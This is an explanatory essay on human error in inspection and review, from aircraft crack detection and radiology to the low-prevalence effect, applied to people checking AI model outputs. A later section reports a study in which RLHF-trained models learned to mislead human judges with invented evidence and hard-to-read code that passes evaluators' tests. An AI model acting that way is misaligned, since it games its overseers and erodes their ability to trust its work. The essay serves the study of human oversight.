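A 30% miss rate is compatible with a 4% overall error rate because most scans are normal. Suppose radiologists with Garland's error rates read 1,000 films, of which 50 are abnormal. They miss 15 of the 50 and raise false alarms on 19 of the 950 normal films, for a total of 34 errors, or 3.4% of all films. With 70 abnormal films, the overall rate would be about 4%. The two estimates come from studies nearly 50 years apart, so the match does not prove that modern radiologists still miss 30% of abnormal films, but a 4% overall error rate is not evidence that they now miss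 fewer.

Accuracy figures for human oversight of a mostly well-behaved model need the same caution. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the faults when faults are rare.

In Garland's research, radiologists also disagreed with one another on 30% of the same cases and with their own earlier readings on 20%. Since they changed their own verdicts that often, some of the misses must come from momentary lapses rather than lack of knowledge. A later analysis of radiology errors that Sanquist and Harrison cite attributes about 42% to failures of perception and many of the rest to errors of interpretation. Searching is thus a smaller part of the problem for radiologists than for the aircraft inspectors.

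### Errors planted in scientific manuscripts

Reading an explanation is more like reviewing a scientific paper than looking for cracks. The reviewer has to understand what the text claims, notice when the evidence does not support it, and sometimes notice what is missing. Experimenters can test how well reviewers do this by inserting errors into a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report.

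In the largest such experiment here, Schroter and colleagues (2008) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomized trials and gave them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found, on average, between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors. This hit rate of roughly 30% is well below the aircraft inspectors' rate on the tie-clips.

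In an earlier experiment, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight errors to a paper, and *The Peer Review Process* reports that no reviewer found more than five. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several such studies, no reviewer found all the errors and some found none.

Reviewers do no better with faults that authors introduce themselves than with planted errors, which might be unusually hard to spot because the experimenter chooses them and the rest of the paper may look respectable. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. Many reporting deficiencies are omissions, such as not explaining how patients were assigned to treatments. However closely they read, reviewers can't find an omission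 unless they know what the paper should have included.

The 30% figure may understate what reviewers can do. A journal reviewer's main job is to advise on whether to publish, and one who has found two fatal errors may see little point in listing a third. Reviewers also fit this work around other jobs, whereas the aircraft inspectors had two days set aside. The experiments did not measure how many errors the same people would find if paid to find all of them, or how many sound passages they would then wrongly criticize.

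*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that attempts to improve reviewing have had mixed results in controlled trials, so training is not an easy solution. The most recent trial it describes added a further review based on reporting guidelines. The results suggested that this might improve papers slightly, but they were inconclusive. Such guidelines do at least address omissions directly, because they list what a trial report should contain.

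The two-stage model needs some adjustment for text. A person who reads every sentence in order is searching systematically and will look at every error. But when the fault is a mismatch between two passages, such as 200 patients on page 2 and 180 on page 9, the reader also has to compare them, and a long paper contains far more possible comparisons than sentences.

### What makes a fault easier to catch

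The size of a crack only sometimes predicts whether inspectors will find it. On the test panels, where every crack started at a rivet and the surroundings looked alike, longer cracks were easier to detect, and the inspectors as a group had a 50% chance of finding a crack 0.13 inches long. When the FAA fitted the same kind of curve to cracks from all over the aircraft, the length with a 50% chance of detection was 4.5 inches, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 72 inches. Length barely predicted detection in that data because a long crack behind a bundle of wires can be harder to see than a short one on a bare panel. Similarly, a serious fault in a transcript may be hard to notice.

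Knowing where to look made a large difference. Two of the cracks on the aircraft were in matching parts on the left and right sides, in a place many inspectors knew as a trouble spot. Several predicted the cracks before they looked, and 11 of the 12 found both. An inspector who already suspects a specific fault only has to confirm or reject it, so they skip most of the search, which is the first stage of Drury's model.

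Written instructions can supply this knowledge if people use them. One task card included a drawing of a typical crack, and the aircraft had a crack in that exact place, partly hidden by other components. Only five inspectors reported it, and one of them credited the drawing. Others had glanced at their cards at the start of a task and then put them aside. Some drawings were little help because they showed the structure from an angle nobody could see once the aircraft was assembled.

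A strong expectation can also narrow the search too much. One inspector was so sure of a crack in a particular spot that he fetched a magnifying glass to look for it, and missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above. The broken frame had a similar effect. Everybody reported it, but only three inspectors mentioned an easily visible 0.75-inch crack about five inches away. Some of the others probably never looked there, but at least one deliberately moved on, reasoning that a repair would replace the whole frame anyway.

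That reasoning may be sound for an aircraft frame, but it is riskier for a model's behavior, because fixing the first fault a reviewer finds may leave a second one in place. For example, a reviewer who sends an answer back as soon as they find an invented citation has not checked the calculation two paragraphs later.

Experience had a limited effect. In a separate FAA experiment with some of the same panels, 12 qualified inspectors found 50% of the cracks, and 12 mechanics and other maintenance workers found 45%. Leach and Morris found no benefit from longer experience in underwater inspection, although the three people with the most aviation experience were among the best at finding flaws on the Boeing 737. Selecting people by aptitude is also difficult. Ann Speed's team gave airport screeners tests of intelligence, eyesight and spatial reasoning, and no test or combination of tests explained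 more than 4% of the differences in accuracy.

Practice at recognizing the specific target looks more promising. Ghylin and colleagues compared experienced screeners who had completed an average of 88 short training sessions on X-ray images with others who had not. The trained group detected bombs better and took an average of 5.7 seconds to report one correctly, against 9.1 seconds for the untrained group. The trained screeners were not faster when they raised a false alarm, which fits the idea that they had learned what bombs look like rather than just how to respond faster.

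How a review task is worded may therefore matter more than the reviewer's seniority. A reviewer told to compare every tool result with the number in the reply knows what fault to look for and where, as in the tie-clip inspection, so a miss rate of 20% to 30% is a reasonable first guess. A reviewer told to read the transcript and report anything worrying has a task closer to that of the journal reviewers, who missed about 70%.

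## What happens when faults are rare or the checking goes on for hours?

Faults were common in several of the inspection experiments. About a quarter of the tie-clips in the FAA's test were cracked, and every manuscript that Schroter and colleagues sent to reviewers contained 14 planted errors. Serious misbehavior by a deployed model is probably much rarer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

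### Rare targets in the laboratory, the clinic and a phone game

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, summarized in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013). Volunteers searched pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage and said whether each contained a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. In a version with several kinds of target, volunteers missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest. A reviewer who checks an AI model's work for both clumsy wording and sabotage is also looking for a mixture of common and rare targets.

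Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether professionals show the effect at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening queue, where 14 radiologists read them as real cases. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

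The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Most of the cancers missed in the clinic were not especially hard to see. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 missed cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should be more motivated with real patients, which would reduce misses in the clinic. They add that nobody can vary prevalence alone, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with realistic prevalence would need thousands of normal cases.

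Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of bags, provides data on even rarer targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analyzed about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a news item from the Association for Psychological Science. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The research paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, reports that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Some of this drop may reflect lack of practice, because players had fewer chances to learn what the rare items looked like.

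According to the paper, one type of target can be far rarer than targets in general. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one possible sign of it. Similarly, if 1 transcript in 100 contained some fault but only 1 in 100,000 contained sabotage, a reviewer's record on the common faults would be little evidence of how well they catch sabotage.

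### Why people miss them

Wolfe and colleagues first suggested that people miss rare targets because they quit too soon. After many pictures without a target, a searcher gives up on each new one a little earlier and sometimes stops before reaching the target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites supporting eye-tracking evidence that people miss many rare targets because they never inspect them. But speed cannot be the whole explanation, because miss rates stayed fairly high when Wolfe's group penalized people for answering too fast.

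People also seem to demand more evidence before they report a rare target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one (the criterion) moved by about 1.8 standard deviations toward answering "absent". Sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons were left out for lack of data.

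An unchanged d′ does not rule out early quitting. Someone who looks at only half of each picture finds fewer targets but also sees fewer harmless objects to mistake for them. Hits and false alarms both fall, much as they would if the person had looked at everything and become more cautious about reporting targets.

In the mammogram experiment, readers missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% in the clinic. Greater caution about reporting cancer in the clinic probably explains only part of that increase. The false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. With the laboratory readers' d′ of about 1.8, a shift in criterion large enough to produce that drop would have raised misses only to about 17%. The rest of the increase could come from less thorough searching, other differences between the settings, or chance, since there were only 50 cancers and the difference in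 false alarms was not statistically significant.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed a simpler reason that people miss rare targets. Someone who has pressed "absent" dozens of times in a row may press it again out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. They had 20 people look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds in 1,400 pictures. Half could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

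| Prevalence | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest targets, so they had seen many of the tools they first reported as absent. Over 94% of all corrections were for misses.

Letting people correct their answers did not work as well on harder pictures. When Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tried it in searches of simulated luggage, the low-prevalence effect remained. A hammer among toys is obvious once seen, but a searcher may look straight at a weapon in a cluttered X-ray and not recognize it. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that habit explained radiologists' errors, because their participants answered in under three seconds on average and a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

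Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*, used another way to keep people from getting into the habit of pressing "absent". Their 18 participants searched X-ray images for metal weapons and explosive devices, and half of the images always contained a target. For some participants, one type appeared in 45% of the images and the other in only 5%. Relative prevalence still affected how well people detected each type. Searching for both types at once also reduced sensitivity (d′) to 1.8, compared with 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for explosives alone. Reviewers may therefore get worse at recognizing each kind of fault when more kinds are added to their checklist.

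An undo button is easy to add and will likely help reviewers correct some slips when they approve short outputs with a single click. It will do little to help a reviewer who has spent 40 minutes on a transcript and has not understood the fault.

### Knowing that faults are rare

Feedback influences the effect, which matters for AI review because reviewers usually can't find out straight away whether a verdict was right. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. At low prevalence, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was no target, so they come to expect none.

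*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared people who searched for a letter T among Ls with and without feedback. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more targets when 20% of the displays contained a T than when 80% did. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox suggests that they suspected they were missing targets and began to accept weaker candidates. A reviewer who finds nothing for weeks might similarly start to report harmless oddities.

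Reviewers who get no feedback may still show the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff found it without giving feedback, though they told participants how common targets would be. The radiologists in the clinic knew from experience that few screening patients have cancer. Expecting faults to be rare seems to be enough to cause the effect, and most people who review a well-behaved model will expect that.

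### Remedies

Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slowing people down, having two people search together, and mixing rare targets with common ones. Only one method raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms. It inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback among long stretches of rare targets without feedback. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) reports that splitting the display into parts and spreading the search over space or time did not work either. Showing people where they had looked also failed to improve their searching.

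Bursts of frequent targets probably work by changing what people expect, and researchers have changed expectations more directly by lying. In one experiment described by Caruso and colleagues, Schwark's group told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses, which made them readier to report targets and better at detecting rare ones. In another, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people report too many, reversing the usual bias. More recent papers add gentler methods, including motivation in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) and reward in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023). An employer could reward reviewers for finding rare faults without deceiving them, though it would have to watch for a rise in false alarms.

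Training people on frequent targets does not reliably prepare them for rare ones. Madhavan and colleagues trained volunteers on sets of luggage images in which 100%, 50% or 20% of the bags contained a weapon, then tested everyone on a set in which 20% did. When the test used unfamiliar weapons, people who had trained with a weapon in every bag detected more of them, but they also raised false alarms on 42% of the harmless bags, compared with 2% for those trained at 20%. When a further experiment showed each group the same number of weapons during training, the people trained with a weapon in every bag no longer detected more weapons but still raised more false alarms.

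Another way to make faults more common is to plant items with known faults in the normal queue. The supervisor then checks whether the reviewer reports them. But raising the prevalence much takes many planted items. If 1 item in 1,000 has a real fault, adding 9 faulty items per 1,000 raises the prevalence to about 1%, and adding 110 raises it to 10%. The mammogram experiment reached about 1% with planted cancers, and the radiologists still missed 30% of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted items did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every case.

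Planted items are more useful for measuring reviewers. Evans and colleagues suggest making them a routine part of quality control, since a clinic otherwise has no quick way of knowing what it missed. The measurement is rough unless there are many items. If a reviewer misses 15 of 50 planted faults, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. The measurement also covers only the kinds of fault the supervisor thought to plant.

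A second reader should help if misses are mostly momentary lapses. To test whether they are, Wolfe (2024) showed people the same difficult search displays twice. If misses are random, someone who misses 30% of targets should miss about 9% both times. The figure should be higher if there are some targets that person can't find. The misses were mostly random, which suggests that a second look by someone else would catch many of them. *Errors in visual search* found the same for clearly visible targets, but people missed more of the hard-to-see ones consistently. Two reviewers who share a blind spot, like the analysts at Palisades who believed a crack could not form there, will both miss the fault.

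Double reading helps only if two people judge the item separately. The pairs in the 2007 experiments worked together on one search, so their failure does not contradict this benefit.

### Hours of checking

Research on long sessions began with wartime radar operators, who had to watch a screen for hours for faint signals that hardly ever came. The psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) imitated this task with a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of the decline happened within the first hour, so limiting sessions to two hours would not have prevented it.

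Reviewing a transcript is easier in one respect, because the text doesn't disappear. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the vigilance experiments used signals that soon vanished, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Someone whose attention lapses during a double jump misses it for good, but a reviewer who notices that their mind has wandered can reread the paragraph. A tired reviewer, though, may not notice or may no longer bother to go back.

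Experiments give some reason to think that the decline is milder when the image stays in view. Fleck and Mitroff's sessions took about 80 minutes, with a chance to rest after every 200 pictures. Half of the participants searched for the rarest targets first and half last, and the order made no systematic difference. The radiologists in the laboratory missed only 12% of the cancers in a session of about three hours. However, neither experiment was designed to measure fatigue, and half of the radiologists' cases contained a cancer, which helps keep a reader alert. A reviewer who spends all afternoon reading mostly faultless transcripts has to cope with both long hours and rare faults.

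### Faults nobody was looking for

People can also miss something large and strange because they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, viewers watch a video and count how often a team passes a ball. A person in a gorilla suit walks into the middle of the game and pounds her chest. About half of viewers fail to report the gorilla, even though they count the passes reasonably well (recounted in Wolfe, 2022).

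Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five papers that tested radiologists, or other people on radiology tasks, with unexpected objects in medical images. In the best known, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Twenty of them did not notice the gorilla. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They regard this mostly as a sign of expertise, because the analysts had learned to ignore details that did not help them match prints.

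That defense is reasonable for gorillas, which have no bearing on a diagnosis. It is less reassuring when the unexpected object matters, such as the large breast mass used in some of the studies in the medical review. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* notes that the radiologists were not looking for gorillas, whereas a doctor who examines a lung scan for pneumonia is also supposed to report a tumor, and can still miss it.

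Reviewers of AI models are in much the same position as that doctor. Someone told to compare every tool result with the reply may miss a line in which the model emails a private file to a stranger. Telling the same person to watch for "anything else unusual" makes them responsible for catching that line but doesn't help them much to find it. It is probably safer to have one person do the narrow check and another read the transcript with no checklist, though this doubles the reading time.

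### What one report is worth

Rare faults cause a further problem that would remain even if reviewers were just as good at finding them. Most of the items a reviewer reports will be sound, because there are so many more sound items to be wrong about. The share of reports that are real faults is

p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

where p is the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The table applies this to one million items with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, so that 1,000 items have a fault and 999,000 do not.

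| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real faults reported | False alarms | Reports per real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 35% | 850 | 349,650 | 412 |
| 70% | 5% | 700 | 49,950 | 72 |
| 69% | 0.06% | 690 | 599 | 2 |

The first row uses the rates of See's weapons inspectors. At those rates, only one report in 412 would be a real fault. If following up each report took 10 minutes, confirming one fault would take almost 69 hours on average. The second row describes a hypothetical, more cautious reviewer who catches fewer faults but needs only 12 hours to confirm each one.

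The third row uses the rates of Fleck and Mitroff's participants who searched for the rarest tools and could not correct their answers. They missed nearly a third of the tools but almost never mistook a toy or a bird for one, so about half of the reports in this row would be real faults. When faults are this rare, whether it is practical to act on the reports depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is likely to be low only when a fault looks nothing like normal behavior, as with a citation to a paper that does not exist. Hints of a hidden motive are much easier to confuse with harmless text.

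Sending every report to a second reviewer leaves fewer reports to act on. Suppose the second reviewer also has a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and makes errors independently of the first. One in six of the items they both report would be a real fault, but they would catch only 49% of the faults. If a report from either reviewer counts, they would catch 91% of the faults, but only one in 108 reported items would be a real fault.

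These calculations keep the hit rate fixed as faults become rare, so they overstate how many faults a reviewer would catch. In the 2005 experiment, the hit rate fell from 93% to 70% as prevalence dropped from 50% to 1%, and in the mammogram experiment it fell from 88% to 70%. Measured in standard deviations, as d′ is, the drops are 0.95 and 0.65. With similar drops, a reviewer who catches 85% of faults when half of the items are faulty would catch between 53% and 65% at a prevalence of 1%. At 1 in 1,000 the hit rate could be even lower, but Caruso and colleagues found few experiments with a prevalence below 1%.

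We also don't know how well these numbers apply to text, because the pooled experiments all used visual search. To find out, researchers could adapt the design of the mammogram experiment. They could plant the same faulty transcripts in a reviewer's ordinary queue and, months later, in a batch where half the transcripts are faulty, then compare the two hit rates. Until someone measures that difference for a given review task, a hit rate from a test full of faults is better treated as an upper estimate of the share of faults the same reviewer will catch in routine use.

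## How well do people check answers and reasoning written by a model?

Most experiments on how well people review text written by models use school arithmetic problems. A reviewer needs only the problem and some arithmetic to look for wrong steps in a model's solution, but needs information about the model itself to tell which steps it relied on to reach its answer. People are fairly good at finding wrong steps in easy problems, but barely better than chance at identifying the steps the model relied on.

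### Planted mistakes and the layout of the page

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues had 125 students check worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a common set of school word problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, without a time limit, and named the wrong step in any solution they rejected. Nine of the ten solutions each contained a different kind of planted mistake, such as a wrong unit conversion, a missing step or an invented fact.

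Every student saw one of four layouts.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Exact wrong step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All four layouts presented the same reasoning. The interactive ones put the problem and a summary of its quantities on the left and the solution on the right, and gave each quantity one color wherever it appeared. Buttons let the student move through the steps. The graph also drew each quantity as a box, with arrows for the calculations that connected them. A student checking the bathroom problem could see the tile size beside the step that used it, without having to remember it or scroll back. Placing bars next to each other in a bar graph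 helps people compare them in a similar way.

The interactive layouts changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change helped. People's verdicts did not differ significantly between these layouts, which suggests that the features they share, such as the summary and the colors, may matter at least as much as the arrows. The time savings were small, and no comparison between two layouts was statistically significant.

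The percentages of correct verdicts can be misleading, because only one of the ten solutions was sound and a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. With plain text, 73.5% correct verdicts could mean that students caught anywhere from 71% to 82% of the flawed solutions, depending on how often they wrongly rejected the sound one. For the graph, the range is 84% to 95%. How often students found the exact step containing the error is a better measure, since a student who rejects every solution still has to choose among several steps.

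Readers of plain text missed between 18% and 29% of the mistakes, close to the usual range for industrial inspection. The arithmetic should have been easy for undergraduates, and nearly every solution in the set was wrong. Reviewers of a mostly reliable model would probably miss more, because people overlook a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

### When more structure doesn't help

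*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) seems at first to contradict this result. Its 50 participants read GPT-5's solutions to problems involving arithmetic, facts or logic. The solutions came in six formats, and some contained a planted error. With ordinary step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound solutions. With a format that states a plan and then carries it out, they located only 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Even so, slightly more participants named the plan format as their favorite than named the step-by-step text.

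These percentages are rough. Each person judged a single problem in all six formats, so each percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgments. Participants could spot an error in one version by comparing it with another. The two experiments also differed in that Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning on the screen, while Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, which changed the wording and length of the reasoning.

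An experiment in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) suggests that making solutions longer can cancel the benefits of structuring them. Schröppel had a model state the goal, premises and partial result of every step, so that readers could check each step by itself. Readers could also click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it used. Repeating the context made the solutions about three times as long as ordinary ones.

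Eighty online participants each judged four solutions to GSM8K math problems, two of them wrong. One group saw the solutions in the new format and the other saw them in plain text. The new-format group judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the plain-text group. The difference was not statistically significant, so the format may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped people find mistakes. The new-format group nevertheless gave its format higher ratings for ease of use (6.1 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale) and usefulness (5.8 against 5.4).

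The model itself made the mistakes in this experiment, and participants were bad at noticing them. Nineteen of the 43 people who read plain text failed to recognize a mistake in either wrong solution, as did 24 of the 37 who read the new format. Plain-text readers therefore recognized mistakes in at most 56% of the wrong solutions they read, and readers of the new format in at most 35%. Guessing would have produced 50% correct verdicts.

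One likely reason is that the model, Llama 3.3 70B, solves about 95% of these problems. The few it gets wrong are probably trickier or more ambiguous than average, and a planted error in a typical problem is easier to spot. A model's failed reasoning may also look much like its successful reasoning. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found that people's reasoning became less coherent when it went wrong, and some people wrote that they were not good at this type of problem. Models' reasoning changed much less, so a reader gets less warning of a mistake.

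In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers of flawed reasoning found missing steps the hardest kind of error to detect, perhaps because they assumed that the missing step was too obvious to mention. Readers who overlooked an error continued to trust the model.

### Which steps did the model rely on?

To find out whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning text influenced the model, an experimenter first needs the correct answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, obtained it by deleting one sentence at a time. They took reasoning texts by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, removed a sentence, and had the model write a later sentence again from the shortened text. In their definition, sentence c influences a later sentence t if

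M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) differ in meaning

where q is the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before t, and M is the next sentence the model writes. The model always chose its most probable token, so only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 four-option questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the only one of the four that influenced the target. They also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. The best scorers earned a bonus.

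In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints.
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters.
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark that the model should first understand the components.

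The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the same fact as the target. When the researchers deleted C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of listing the length of a sprint. Deleting B did not change the target, presumably because the model could still read the 60 meters in the problem.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a technical background or previous experience with reasoning text.

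Agreement between readers was not much help either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was right 40% of the time, according to the paper's results section. The abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 comes to 42%. Lim and colleagues found that readers often disagree even about which step of a solution leads most directly to its answer. Their participants' agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

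The 29% may not be a good measure of how badly people understand models. Deleting one sentence is only one way to define whether an answer depends on it, and it overlooks information that appears twice. If another sentence repeats the information in sentence B, deleting B may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model may well have used B when it was there.

Some of the dependencies would also be of little interest to a reviewer. In a problem about discounted glasses, the target is "Wait, is that right?", and the sentence that influenced it is "Okay, let's see." Failing to predict a model's turns of phrase is less serious than failing to see where a number came from, but participants also got questions about numbers wrong. In the target sentence of a problem about sheep in three cities, the model calculates four times 20. Most participants favored the sentence that introduced the factor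 of four, although the model had repeated that fact just before the target. The correct answer was the sentence saying that Seattle had 20 sheep.

A trained reader might learn to look for such repetitions, or to expect that phrases like "let me break this down" affect what comes next. Participants had no such training, and their experience with AI tools is a poor substitute. Results also varied by model: 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, which is below chance, for Qwen3-32B. Both models date from 2025, and current models' reasoning texts may be easier or harder to interpret.

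For now, a reviewer who needs to know what influenced a sentence should run the deletions rather than guess. A text of 20 sentences requires 171 deletions, which a computer can do quickly if the reviewer can make the model continue from an edited text. A text of 1,000 sentences requires about half a million.

### Models trained to satisfy their judges

In the experiments so far, nobody had trained the model to get past the people checking it. But developers do train models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training can reward the model for producing more of them.

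*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people check the outputs of two small models, now several generations old. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each short program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
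|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

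The reading task had a three-minute limit, but its passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which take about 16 minutes to read at an average speed. The freelancers could at best look up a few claims and judge whether the rest sounded plausible.

The training also had a problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

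Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and the original measurements of the judges still stand. People under time pressure approved most of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue persuasively. It is still unclear how often ordinary training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates its effect.

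### Experts and research mathematics

Mathematicians now review proofs by much stronger models and can take as long as they need, which tests human checking better than giving freelancers three minutes. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research with unpublished solutions, and experts referee AI systems' proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a set of problems created, tested and graded between March and June 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), four systems submitted 39 proofs for the set's ten problems, and at least two referees reported on each proof.

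In the third batch, in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten problems and a system called ProofCouncil passed nine, though a proof with minor errors could still pass. A wrong proof could score lower than a blank page, which scored zero, so the scores accounted for the time experts lose on wrong proofs.

Checking a model's reasoning can take a lot of work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) needed more than 500 hours of human work to label the steps of models' answers to difficult mathematics problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) let judges decline to grade a proof that they found too complex or convoluted. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), a proof discovered with AI, was released before anyone had independently worked through every long argument by hand.

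In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed what people had established about ten results six weeks after OpenAI announced them. By then, other people had reused the method of one proof. For another result, people had confirmed that a well-known conjecture was false but had not independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim.

None of these projects measures how many errors an expert misses, because they all treat the referees' verdicts as the ground truth. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the second batch to test automatic checkers, keeps only proofs on which the referees agreed. This makes the test cleaner but removes the cases that would reveal most about the referees' mistakes.

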